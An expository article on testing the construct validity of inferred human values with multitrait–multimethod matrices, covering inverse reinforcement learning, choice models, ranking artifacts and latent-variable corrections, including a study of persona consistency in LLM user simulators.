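# Construct Validity and Multitrait–Multimethod Tests of Inferred Human Values

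## Why inferred values need a validity test

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or concern for the environment. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. It now also applies to estimates of what people value, which economists, psychologists and AI developers infer from what people do, say and feel. Such an estimate is a number or ordering that expresses how much a person cares about something. An AI system may act on it, even though there is no known correct answer to check it against.

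Suppose that a commuter, Marta, lets a navigation system plan her drives. She has taken the quickest route on nearly every working day, through a congested center where the car burns a lot of fuel. On a questionnaire, she ranks sustainability first and saving time last. When she thinks it over with accident figures and her earlier answers in front of her, she concludes that safety should determine the route, because her children ride in the back. A wristband that records skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, indicates that she is calm only on the river road, the slowest and most comfortable route. The four estimates of what she values most are therefore time, sustainability, safety and comfort. There is an argument for having the system use any of them. Her choices used real time and fuel, her ranking is her own account of herself, her considered judgment drew on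 the most information, and her skin conductance is not shaped by a wish to look good. These are reasons to take each method seriously, but they do not show that its result is what Marta values.

### Inferring values from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. For most of what people do, nobody knows how to write it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behavior and searches for the reward function that would make that behavior sensible. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this method and its counterpart in econometrics, which econometricians developed independently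 with nearly the same equations. The largest real-world application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

A choice model links the reward to the behavior. AI researchers call the standard one Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the multinomial logit. It gives option *a* the probability

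P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b)),

where r(a) is the reward of option *a*, the sum runs over every option *b* on offer, and β is the "rationality parameter". The probability of choosing an option rises with its reward. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows toward infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. The reward itself is usually a weighted sum of features, r(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + …, where the features might be travel time and fuel. For decisions that unfold over time, r(a) gives way to the immediate reward plus the discounted reward that the person can expect afterwards.

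*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Marta's. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at −5.6 overall and the highway at −5.4. She prefers the highway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, the value she weights more heavily. In the choice model, this difference of 0.2 means that she takes the highway about 55% of the time if β is 1 and about 88% if β is 10.

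Fitting infers the weights from the recorded trips. The algorithm starts with trial weights, calculates how much time and fuel the predicted trips would use, compares these totals with the recorded ones, and adjusts the weights until they agree. The resulting weights make the recorded choices most probable. They are something like exchange rates, expressing how many minutes a driver will apparently give up to save a liter of fuel. Their overall size is arbitrary because only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so a person with doubled weights and half the β would choose in exactly the same way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes looks like one with a rescaled reward. The weights also depend on units. If an analyst records time in seconds instead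 of minutes, the weight on time shrinks by a factor of sixty, even though nothing about Marta has changed.

### Why good predictions are not enough

Weights that predict Marta's driving may still misdescribe what she cares about, because the model of how she chooses may be wrong. In the standard model, every departure from the highest reward counts as random noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that people's departures are often systematic. The framing of a question, an anchor or an immediate payoff pushes choices in a consistent direction, and the fitted reward then includes the bias. Ignorance and constraints can also distort the reward. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will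 conclude that they wanted a walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that an apparent preference for staying home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards can be misleading when a dataset omits something the decision-maker could see. A model with these errors can still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans note that if a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. According to the editor's note to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an analyst cannot simply learn the biases and the reward together from the same choices, so any model of human choice that researchers write by hand is likely to be incomplete.

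An inferred reward cannot be checked against a more accurate measurement, because human values "are never directly observed", as Steinhardt and Evans put it. A good fit to behavior also constrains the reward very little. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can always reproduce a person's behavior perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward generally differs from the true one, because it mixes what the person wants now with what the person expects to follow. Two rewards that predict the same trips on today's roads can then predict different trips once the roads change. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, but that result assumes the choice model is correct. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if a choice model cannot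 explain behavior when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behavior.

Researchers don't know a real person's true values, but they can test an inference method on simulated agents whose values they set themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this in two scenarios to evaluate their method for learning value systems from demonstrations. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and proximity, the method recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. The second scenario used a road network inspired by Shanghai's and three values. One agent put a weight of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The learned weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, although the learned policy chose the same routes, apart from ties. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weightings of efficiency and sustainability can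 explain the same trips. If the agent had been a real driver, the method would have attributed to her a concern for the environment that she did not have, and no one could have noticed the error without knowing her true weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to real-world data.

### Construct, indicator, reliability, validity

Psychologists faced the same lack of an answer key long before, and their vocabulary applies here. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Marta's concern for sustainability is a construct. An indicator is something observable that should vary with the construct, such as the fuel she burns or the rank she gives sustainability on a questionnaire. A fitted reward weight is also an indicator.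 It is a score that an analyst computes from behavior, and it may or may not reflect the construct.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it by repeating the measurement. A measure is valid to the extent that this non-random variance comes from differences between people in the construct. A measure can therefore be reliable without being valid. If childcare keeps Marta at home every Saturday, a count of her Saturday trips will be the same every week, but it will be a poor measure of how much she likes being at home. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that researchers often conflate the two properties, even though reliability is necessary for construct validity but does not guarantee it. In inverse reinforcement learning, recording ten times as many trips will reduce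 the random error in Marta's weights but will not correct a wrong assumption in the choice model, so the analyst will become more confident in the same mistake.

### Validation without a criterion

The usual way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion, an outcome its users already accept as what they care about. An employer who wants productive workers can compare scores on a wooden-block test with the workers' later output. No such outcome exists for anxiety or rigidity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a psychiatrist rating a patient also works from a limited sample of behavior, such as the patient leaning over to straighten a desk blotter, so the rating is another fallible indicator rather than a criterion.

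They proposed testing a theory and a measure together. The investigator writes down a "nomological network", a set of statements that connect the construct to other constructs and to things one can observe. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, explains the term as "lawful network". The statements may be statistical and the network sketchy, but at least some must be tied to observations, so that the network yields predictions that could fail. If the predictions hold, the investigator may continue to treat the test as a measure of the construct.

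Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible. A theory of anxiety predicts the positive correlations, but they would not have ruled out ambition on their own. The negligible correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation.

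A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be false, or the experiment may have been flawed, and the failure does not show which. An investigator who repairs the theory to fit the result has to collect fresh data before relying on it. Validity is also a matter of degree. In another of their examples, a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of .60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests, tentatively, that at least 36% does. The share that reflects creativity therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a range that further studies could narrow.

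The same reasoning applies to Marta's weight on sustainability. If it reflects concern for the environment, it should go with a high place for sustainability in her ranking. It should also help to predict decisions that were not used in the fitting, such as whether she takes a train that costs the same and takes as long as driving. It should not rise and fall with her weight on saving time. However, Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Most evidence of this kind also consists of correlations across many people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people does not by itself describe what goes on within one person. A measure could therefore sort commuters correctly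 without showing what motivates Marta.

### Four methods and their errors

A method, in what follows, is a way of obtaining a value estimate, and there are four.

An analyst infers revealed preferences from what a person picks or does. The typical error is to mistake constraints, habits and false beliefs for values.

Stated preferences are what a person reports in words, ratings or rankings. They are prone to self-presentation and to answering habits. Cronbach and Meehl describe one such habit, the tendency to say "probably true" rather than "certainly true" regardless of the item.

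Reflective judgments are those a person endorses after considering reasons, consequences and their own earlier answers. The person may give good reasons that have little to do with what motivates them, which is a real concern if fast intuitions drive most moral judgment, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds.

Affective measures record feelings or their correlates in the body and brain, such as skin conductance. They are often ambiguous, since sweaty palms can accompany fear, ambition or heat.

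Because these errors have different sources, agreement between methods is more informative than agreement within one method. Two questionnaires may agree because Marta flatters herself on both. If a questionnaire agrees with several months of driving that she never expected anyone to study, her wish to look good is a much less likely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl had already argued that successful predictions about very different kinds of behavior count for more than predictions about similar ones. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into explicit criteria for reading a table of correlations.

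## How the multitrait–multimethod matrix works

Every test score reflects how a trait was measured as well as the trait itself. A questionnaire on anxiety also picks up how readily people agree with statements, and a supervisor's rating of diligence also picks up how much the supervisor likes the employee. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, use "trait" to mean a construct; in this report, the traits are values such as benevolence. They call each test a "trait-method unit", a particular trait combined with a particular way of measuring it. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the measurement procedure. To gauge it, they recommend measuring several traits by each of several methods and tabulating the correlations among all the measures in a multitrait–multimethod matrix.

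### Four kinds of cell and four criteria

Any two measures in the matrix either share a trait or do not, and either share a method or do not. There are therefore four kinds of cell:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Reliability | Validity coefficient |
| Different traits | Heterotrait-monomethod correlation | Heterotrait-heteromethod correlation |

A validity coefficient is the correlation between measures of the same trait obtained by different methods. Campbell and Fiske regard reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, because methods can be more or less alike. When two measures share a method but not a trait, their correlation reflects both any real relationship between the traits and any effect of the shared method. Measures that share neither trait nor method should correlate least, so their correlations serve as a baseline.

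The criteria for reading the matrix come in this order:

1. The validity coefficients should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further study.
2. Each validity coefficient should be higher than the correlations that its two measures have with other traits measured by the other method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations that they have with other traits measured by the same method.
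4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations under every method and combination of methods. If achievement goes with security more than with benevolence in people's choices, it should do so in their rankings too.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske set no numerical threshold for "large enough".

Many tests fail to beat the baseline, even though the requirement seems easy to meet. In one matrix that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same four traits. The validity coefficients ran from .10 to .16, and only the one for school drive exceeded its baseline. The peer ratings of different traits correlated with one another at .63 to .78, not far below their reliabilities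 of .74 to .89. Apparently, children with a good reputation among their classmates were rated highly on every trait.

The comparison within a method is even harder to pass. Most measures in Campbell and Fiske's made-up example fail it, and they considered this typical of research on individual differences. Their best real data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. For the most successful traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only .31 to .46. In one exception to the expected pattern, self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness (.46).

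Researchers still use the criteria, though with reservations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, that the original rules include no formal tests of the comparisons, and that traits and methods are often hard to distinguish. They keep the logic of the criteria but apply it to correlations between latent variables, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for measurement error.

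### Why one value or one method is not enough

A researcher who measures one value by two methods has a single validity coefficient and nothing to compare it with. In Campbell and Fiske's example of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also at .46 with an objective measure of effort. Measuring intelligence alone would have made the ratings look reasonably valid, without showing that they were just as strongly related to effort.

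When one method measures many values, a high correlation between two of them may mean that the values are related or that the method pushes both scores in the same direction. In a study of attitudes toward authority, interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of .64 between attitude toward one's father and attitude toward one's boss. On its own, this would have supported the idea of a general attitude toward authority. But when the researchers took one attitude from the interview and the other from a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlations were .19 and .08, so most of the apparent link came from the interview.

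The methods also have to be different enough, because any method variance they share raises every correlation between them, including the validity coefficients. Only the margin over the baseline is then informative. Campbell and Fiske think this relative validity may be all one can hope for in practice. They also point out that two clearly distinct methods are enough to demonstrate convergence, but no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait. For example, if a matrix separates benevolence from achievement but doesn't include the wish to be liked, benevolence may still be indistinguishable from that wish.

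### An invented example with three values

Suppose 150 people choose between pairs of job offers. The offers differ in promotion prospects, usefulness to others and job stability, and a choice model estimates each person's weights for achievement, benevolence and security. The same people then rank twelve values, including these three. The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses and validity coefficients are in bold.

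| | Achievement, choices | Benevolence, choices | Security, choices | Achievement, rankings | Benevolence, rankings | Security, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, choices | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Benevolence, choices | 0.10 | (0.78) | | | | |
| Security, choices | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.76) | | | |
| Achievement, rankings | **0.45** | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.82) | | |
| Benevolence, rankings | −0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | −0.20 | (0.84) | |
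| Security, rankings | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.15** | −0.15 | 0.05 | (0.75) |

Benevolence passes because its validity coefficient of 0.50 is well above zero and its correlations with other values are all 0.15 or lower, both within and between methods.

The choice-based weight on achievement correlates at 0.45 with the rank people give to achievement, which is about as good as the best of the trainee psychologists' traits and well above the baseline. However, it correlates more strongly, at 0.55, with the choice-based weight on security. The job offers are a more likely explanation than a real link between the two values, because achievement and security correlate at only 0.20 and 0.10 when one is measured by choices and the other by rankings. If the posts with the best promotion prospects were also the most stable, anyone who picked them would seem to want both. The simulated roads in the previous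 section had the same problem, because the faster ones also saved fuel. The analyst should write new offers in which promotion and stability vary independently.

This verdict depends on a difference of 0.10, and Marsh and colleagues' complaint about missing tests applies to it. A standard test for comparing two correlations that share a measure gives p ≈ 0.23 with 150 people. A difference of this size would need about 400 people to reach significance at the 5% level.

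The two measures of security do not converge. Their correlation is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.30 in a sample of 150 people. A much larger sample could make a correlation of this size statistically significant, but the measures would still share only about 2% of their variance. Both measures are fairly reliable, so random error does not explain the low correlation. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities for such cases: neither method measures the trait, one of them does not, or the trait is not a single thing. All three are possible here. For instance, people who want a stable job may not be the ones who rank security highly as a principle, because the word may make them think of crime or war. The choice-based measure also correlates slightly more with ranked achievement (0.20) than with ranked security, which hints that this measure is at fault.

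The remaining criterion is that the correlations among the values follow the same pattern across the whole matrix. Achievement and benevolence are the least correlated pair throughout, but achievement and security are the most correlated pair everywhere except within the rankings. With only three pairs, this is weak evidence either way.

### Reward weights: settling the scale

The example assumed that different people's weights are comparable. But a choice model determines only the product of a person's weights and the rationality parameter β. If Ben has the same weights as Ana but three times her β, and the analyst assumes the same β for both, Ben will seem to care three times as much as Ana about achievement, benevolence and security.

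Across many people, this creates correlations between the fitted weights on unrelated values. Suppose the true weights on two values are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and β varies independently of them with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each fitted weight is the true weight multiplied by β. The fitted weights have a covariance of 0.5² = 0.25 and each has a variance of (1 + 0.5²)(1 + 0.3²) − 1 = 0.3625, so they correlate at 0.25/0.3625, or about 0.69. Economists know the effect well, and *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) examines it as one of several sources of correlation between weights. It probably does not explain the 0.55 in the example, because it would also have raised the other two correlations among the choice-based weights.

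An analyst therefore has to fix the scale before computing any correlations. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes two equivalent ways to do this. The usual one fixes the size of the random error and estimates all the weights. The other fixes the weight of one attribute, typically cost, and expresses the rest relative to it. If salary is the fixed attribute, Ben's weight on achievement becomes the pay he would give up for better prospects, and β cancels out. The drawback for the matrix is that someone who hardly cares about pay will seem to value everything else enormously, so the weights may again rise and fall together. Making each person's weights sum to one also fixes the scale, but it imposes the same constraint as a ranking.

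These choices do not alter the model's predictions, but they can alter the matrix. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that only some of the quantities economists compute from choice models depend on the normalization, so researchers have to check each one. A correlation across people stays the same if everyone's weights change by the same factor, as when the analyst switches from minutes to seconds, but it can change if the factor differs from person to person.

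When decisions unfold over time, more than the scale of the reward is undetermined. An analyst can assign a number to every situation, add it (discounted) to the reward when the person arrives there, and subtract it when the person leaves. This "potential shaping" changes when the reward arrives, but it shifts the totals of all paths from the same starting point by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and positive rescaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the total reward by a positive constant and adding another constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that the rewards for steps a person can never reach can also vary freely. So two people with identical priorities could be assigned rewards that look quite different.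 The simplest precaution is to fit the same small set of features to everyone.

### Rankings: negative correlations by construction

Rankings have a fixed scale, but they tie the values to one another. Everyone who ranks *k* values hands out the same total number of points, so the total does not vary between people. If the scores have equal variances σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Setting this to zero gives

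ρ = −1/(k − 1).

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) point out in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that with three scales the average correlation will be about −0.5, whatever the true relationships are. With twelve scales it is −0.09, and with thirty it is −0.03. The example uses twelve ranked values because, with only three, the correlations within the rankings could not have been as close to zero as they are in the table.

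The constraint also affects the comparison between methods. When scores sum to a constant, their covariances with any outside measure sum to zero. If the choice-based weight on benevolence correlates positively with the rank of benevolence, it must correlate negatively with at least one other rank. With a short list, this lowers the baseline and makes the validity coefficient look more distinctive than it is.

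Scores of this kind, which psychologists call ipsative, can also reverse how people rank on a measure. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, illustrates this with ten fictitious graduate students. One scores 600 on a qualifying examination and another scores 500. Clemans puts all their measures on a common scale and then shifts each student's scores so that they sum to 100. The first student now has 23.5 on the examination and the second has 29.2, because the first did even better on other measures. Each student's own scores stay in the same order, but they can no longer be used to compare students in absolute terms.

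Subtracting each person's average has a similar effect on data that involve no ranking. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression predictions, reports a matrix of nine symptoms and five protocols. After the subtraction, the average correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol fell from .31 to −.07, and the average correlation for the same symptom under different protocols fell from .74 to .62. The discriminant evidence therefore looked stronger and the convergent evidence weaker, although the underlying observations were the same.

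One remedy is to have people rate each value separately, but this brings back response habits that rankings suppress, such as agreeing with everything. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares prefer to keep the comparisons and change the scoring. Their model uses a person's comparisons to estimate how strongly they hold each trait, instead of adding up points. Chawota (2026), in *It's All Relative*, finds that this type of scoring reduces the problem but does not fully remove it unless some blocks contain items of unequal desirability. Chawota also links ipsative scores to weaker construct validity but greater resistance to faking.

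### Agreement across people and within one person

Each correlation in the matrix is calculated across people. A validity coefficient of 0.50 for benevolence means that people whose choices give it more weight than other people's do also tend to rank it higher than other people do. It does not mean that a given person's top value is the same in their choices and their statements. The four people below have scores from 0 to 10 for achievement, benevolence and security, in that order. Their choices are the same in both cases, and only their stated ratings differ.

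| Person | Choices | Statements, case 1 | Statements, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 6, 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 9, 6, 3 |
| Ben | 9, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 7 | 7, 4, 3 |
| Chloe | 7, 6, 1 | 1, 6, 7 | 9, 4, 1 |
| David | 7, 4, 3 | 1, 4, 9 | 7, 6, 1 |

In case 1 the matrix is perfect, with all three validity coefficients at 1 and all correlations between different values at 0. Yet everyone's choices put achievement first and security last, while their statements do the reverse. This conflict doesn't affect the matrix because stated achievement is always six points below chosen achievement and stated security is always six points above chosen security, and constant shifts don't change correlations across people. Standardizing each value across people would hide the conflict, because Ben is above average on achievement by both methods.

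In case 2, all three validity coefficients are 0, but each person's two profiles rank the values in the same order and correlate at 0.80 or more.

A system that serves one person needs agreement within that person. Marta's navigation system has to determine whether safety outweighs time for her, and knowing that she cares more about safety than most commuters does not help. Agreement across people matters for other tasks, such as deciding which users get a new safety feature first. Within-person agreement requires scores for different values to be on a common scale, because otherwise it makes no sense to say that one value ranks above another.

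Even a high within-person correlation can be misleading, as case 2 shows. All four people have the same order of priorities, so a system could have predicted that order without learning anything about each person. Ben's statements match David's choices exactly but fit Ben's own less well. A stricter test is therefore whether a person's statements fit that person's own choices better than they fit other people's.

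It is not always clear which kind of agreement a published result measures. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people a questionnaire on the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory and more than a hundred everyday dilemmas whose options each expressed one of these values. They report a correlation of 0.41 between the values people professed and the values they acted on. This correlation appears to compare the average questionnaire profile of 47 people with their average profile of choices. If so, it describes the group and does not establish either kind of agreement. In the table above, the same calculation would give −1 in case 1 and 1 in case 2.

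### A test on simulated users

A recent application of the matrix uses language models instead of human respondents. Developers of AI assistants often test them on user simulators, which are language models instructed to play a particular person. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, asked whether such a persona acts in line with its self-description. They measured six facets of personality, such as assertiveness and productiveness, by three methods. The model, in character, filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 situations, and answered 18 open-ended questions. Another language model scored the open-ended answers.

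The main dataset contained 75 personas based on fictional characters and public figures. Zhang and colleagues described each persona in five ways and had four models play it. For each of these 20 combinations, they tested six facets with three pairs of methods, for a total of 360 tests. The validity coefficient was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It exceeded the correlations with other facets measured by the other method in 79%, and those with other facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of the tests. They held in 75% and 63% of the tests on two further datasets, where the personas came from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots.

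Most of the failures were in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test on all three datasets. Creative imagination did worst on the main dataset, where it passed the between-method comparison in 33% of its tests and the within-method comparison in 18%. On the chatbot datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the weakest. Both facets belong to the same broad trait, open-mindedness, so they should be hard to tell apart. As in the invented example, nearly everything converged, and the problems appeared only in comparisons with other traits.

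These tests measured the personality of language-model personas, not the values of people. The three methods are also less independent than they seem, because one model produced all the answers. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks cannot rule out a bias common to all three, and some of their results suggest that the methods can agree closely even when they are inaccurate. On the main dataset, when the model had to infer the persona from dialogue, its self-descriptions correlated at only about 0.30 with ratings by an online community, but at 0.68 to 0.81 with its choices in the situations. The community ratings are crude, which lowers the first correlation somewhat, but the same pattern would appear if the model invented a coherent character from little evidence.

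They also applied a stricter test, which checks whether a persona's behavior fits its own self-description better than anyone else's. Among 75 personas, the self-description closest to a persona's choices was its own 15% of the time, and the one closest to its open-ended answers was its own 10% of the time. Guessing would succeed 1.3% of the time, so the profiles contain something specific to each persona, though usually not enough to identify it.

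Using a language model as judge raises a further doubt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models described themselves with how they behaved. For responsiveness, a model's self-description correlated at .53 with other language models' ratings of its behavior but at only .18 with human readers' ratings. This was one trait out of five, and the difference was only just significant (p = .04). If the difference is real, a self-description and a machine-scored answer can agree for reasons that human readers would not recognize. The situational choices in Zhang and colleagues' study avoid this problem because they have fixed scores and need no judge.

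## Separating the value from the method and the noise

A correlation between two value estimates depends on how closely the values are related, how noisy the estimates are, and what their methods have in common. Noise pulls correlations toward zero, and a shared method usually raises them. Two raw correlations can therefore differ even when the underlying values are equally related.

### Correcting for noise

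If a measure has a reliability of 0.78, then 78% of its variance is not random error. Random errors in two measures do not correlate with each other, so they add to the variance of each measure without adding to what the two share. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities and the "true" correlation is the one between the scores without their random error. Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) gives an estimate of the true one. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation.

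In the invented study of 150 people, the two measures of benevolence correlated at 0.50, with reliabilities of 0.78 for choices and 0.84 for rankings. Dividing 0.50 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, 0.81, gives a corrected correlation of 0.62. For security, the correction raises the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.20, so noise does not explain why those two measures disagreed.

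Because a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the formula also sets a ceiling on the observed correlation. The two benevolence measures could not have correlated above 0.81 even if they had measured the same thing. If both reliabilities were 0.40, the ceiling would be 0.40, and an observed correlation of 0.36 would indicate almost perfect agreement. This matters for measures of risk preference because choice tasks tend to be less reliable than questionnaires.

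The ceiling holds only if the errors are independent. If people make their choices and fill in the questionnaire on the same afternoon, a passing mood can affect both, and the observed correlation may exceed the ceiling. Corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1 because of correlated errors, sampling error or underestimated reliabilities.

A more serious limitation is that reliability estimates do not separate the effect of the value from the effect of the method. In the invented study, the job offers probably inflated the correlation of 0.55 between the choice-based weights on achievement and security. Correcting for unreliability raises it further, to 0.71.

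### A score as value, method and error

To remove the effect of the method as well, researchers need a model that contains it. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, sets out the standard one, which treats each score as a sum:

score = a·V + m·M + e.

V is the person's standing on the value, M is a tendency that affects all of that person's scores from the same method, and e is error. (A constant drops out when scores are standardized.) The loadings a and m show how strongly the score depends on V and M. If V, M and the score all have a variance of 1, then a² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the value and m² is the share from the method. Values may correlate with other values, and methods with other methods, but the model assumes that values, methods and errors are unrelated to one another. V and M are latent variables, meaning they are not observed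 directly. The analyst specifies which scores depend on which V and M, and a program searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix.

Maul points out that a "method factor" such as M varies across people, not across methods. With oral exams, it might be a talent for speaking. With choices, an obvious candidate is the rationality parameter β. In the earlier calculation, where β multiplied each person's true weights, 69% of the variance in a fitted weight comes from β and 25% from the true weight. The other 6% comes from their interaction, which an additive model cannot represent. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, regard such interactions between trait and method as a weakness of the additive model and mention models that multiply the two as a possible solution.

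Suppose every measure in a study has 36% value variance, 25% method variance and 39% error, so it loads 0.6 on its value and 0.5 on its method. Suppose also that different values correlate at 0.3 and different methods are uncorrelated. The correlation between any two measures is the value share times the correlation between their values, plus the method share times the correlation between their methods.

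| Pair of measures | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, different methods | 0.36 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.36 |
| Different values, same method | 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.358 |
| Different values, different methods | 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.108 |

Both methods measure exactly the same value, but their scores correlate at only 0.36, which is the share of variance that comes from the value. Repeating a measurement by the same method would give a reliability of 0.61, because the method's effect on the scores repeats too. Correcting for attenuation therefore raises the correlation only to 0.59, and method variance accounts for the remaining gap between 0.59 and 1.

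About 70% of the correlation between different values within a method comes from the method (0.25 out of 0.358). The correction also gives 0.59 here, nearly twice the real correlation of 0.3 between the values. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, that a validity coefficient should exceed the correlations within a method, is met by only 0.002, so a real sample would be about as likely to fail it as to meet it.

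The baseline of 0.108 reflects only the real correlation between the values, weakened by method and error. Dividing it by 0.36 recovers that correlation, 0.3. An analyst who knew only the three observed correlations could recover the other quantities in a similar way. For example, subtracting 0.108 from 0.358 gives the method share, 0.25.

This reasoning assumes that the methods are uncorrelated, which is unusual. A review cited in *Exhuming the Rindskopf Reparameterization* (Fan, 2015) found that methods in published matrices correlate at .31 on average. With that correlation, the validity coefficient in the example would rise to 0.44 and the baseline to 0.19, but the margin would stay at 0.25.

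### How the main variants treat the method

The correlated-methods model has one factor for each value and one for each method, and lets the method factors correlate. It comes closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea. Marsh and colleagues call it a gold standard in concept but not in practice, because it so often fails to produce a usable solution. A simpler version assumes that the methods are uncorrelated.

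The correlated-errors model replaces method factors with correlations between the errors of measures that share a method, and it assumes that errors from different methods are uncorrelated. It is much easier to estimate, but if the methods are correlated, it attributes their shared variance to the values. In the example with methods correlated at 0.31, it would estimate the value share at 44% instead of 36% and the correlation between values at 0.42 instead of 0.3. Fan found the same bias in simulated data, where the model overestimated correlations between traits by 0.17 on average.

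Eid introduced the reference-method model, in which one method has no method factor, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*. If the analyst takes choices as the reference, the benevolence factor is benevolence as choices measure it, and the method factor for rankings contains the reliable variance in rankings that choices don't predict. In the worked example, choices would predict about 35% of the reliable variance in the rankings, and the model would assign the other 65% to the method factor. But the value itself accounts for 59% of the reliable variance in the rankings, so a large "method" share in this model does not mean that rankings are mostly an artifact.

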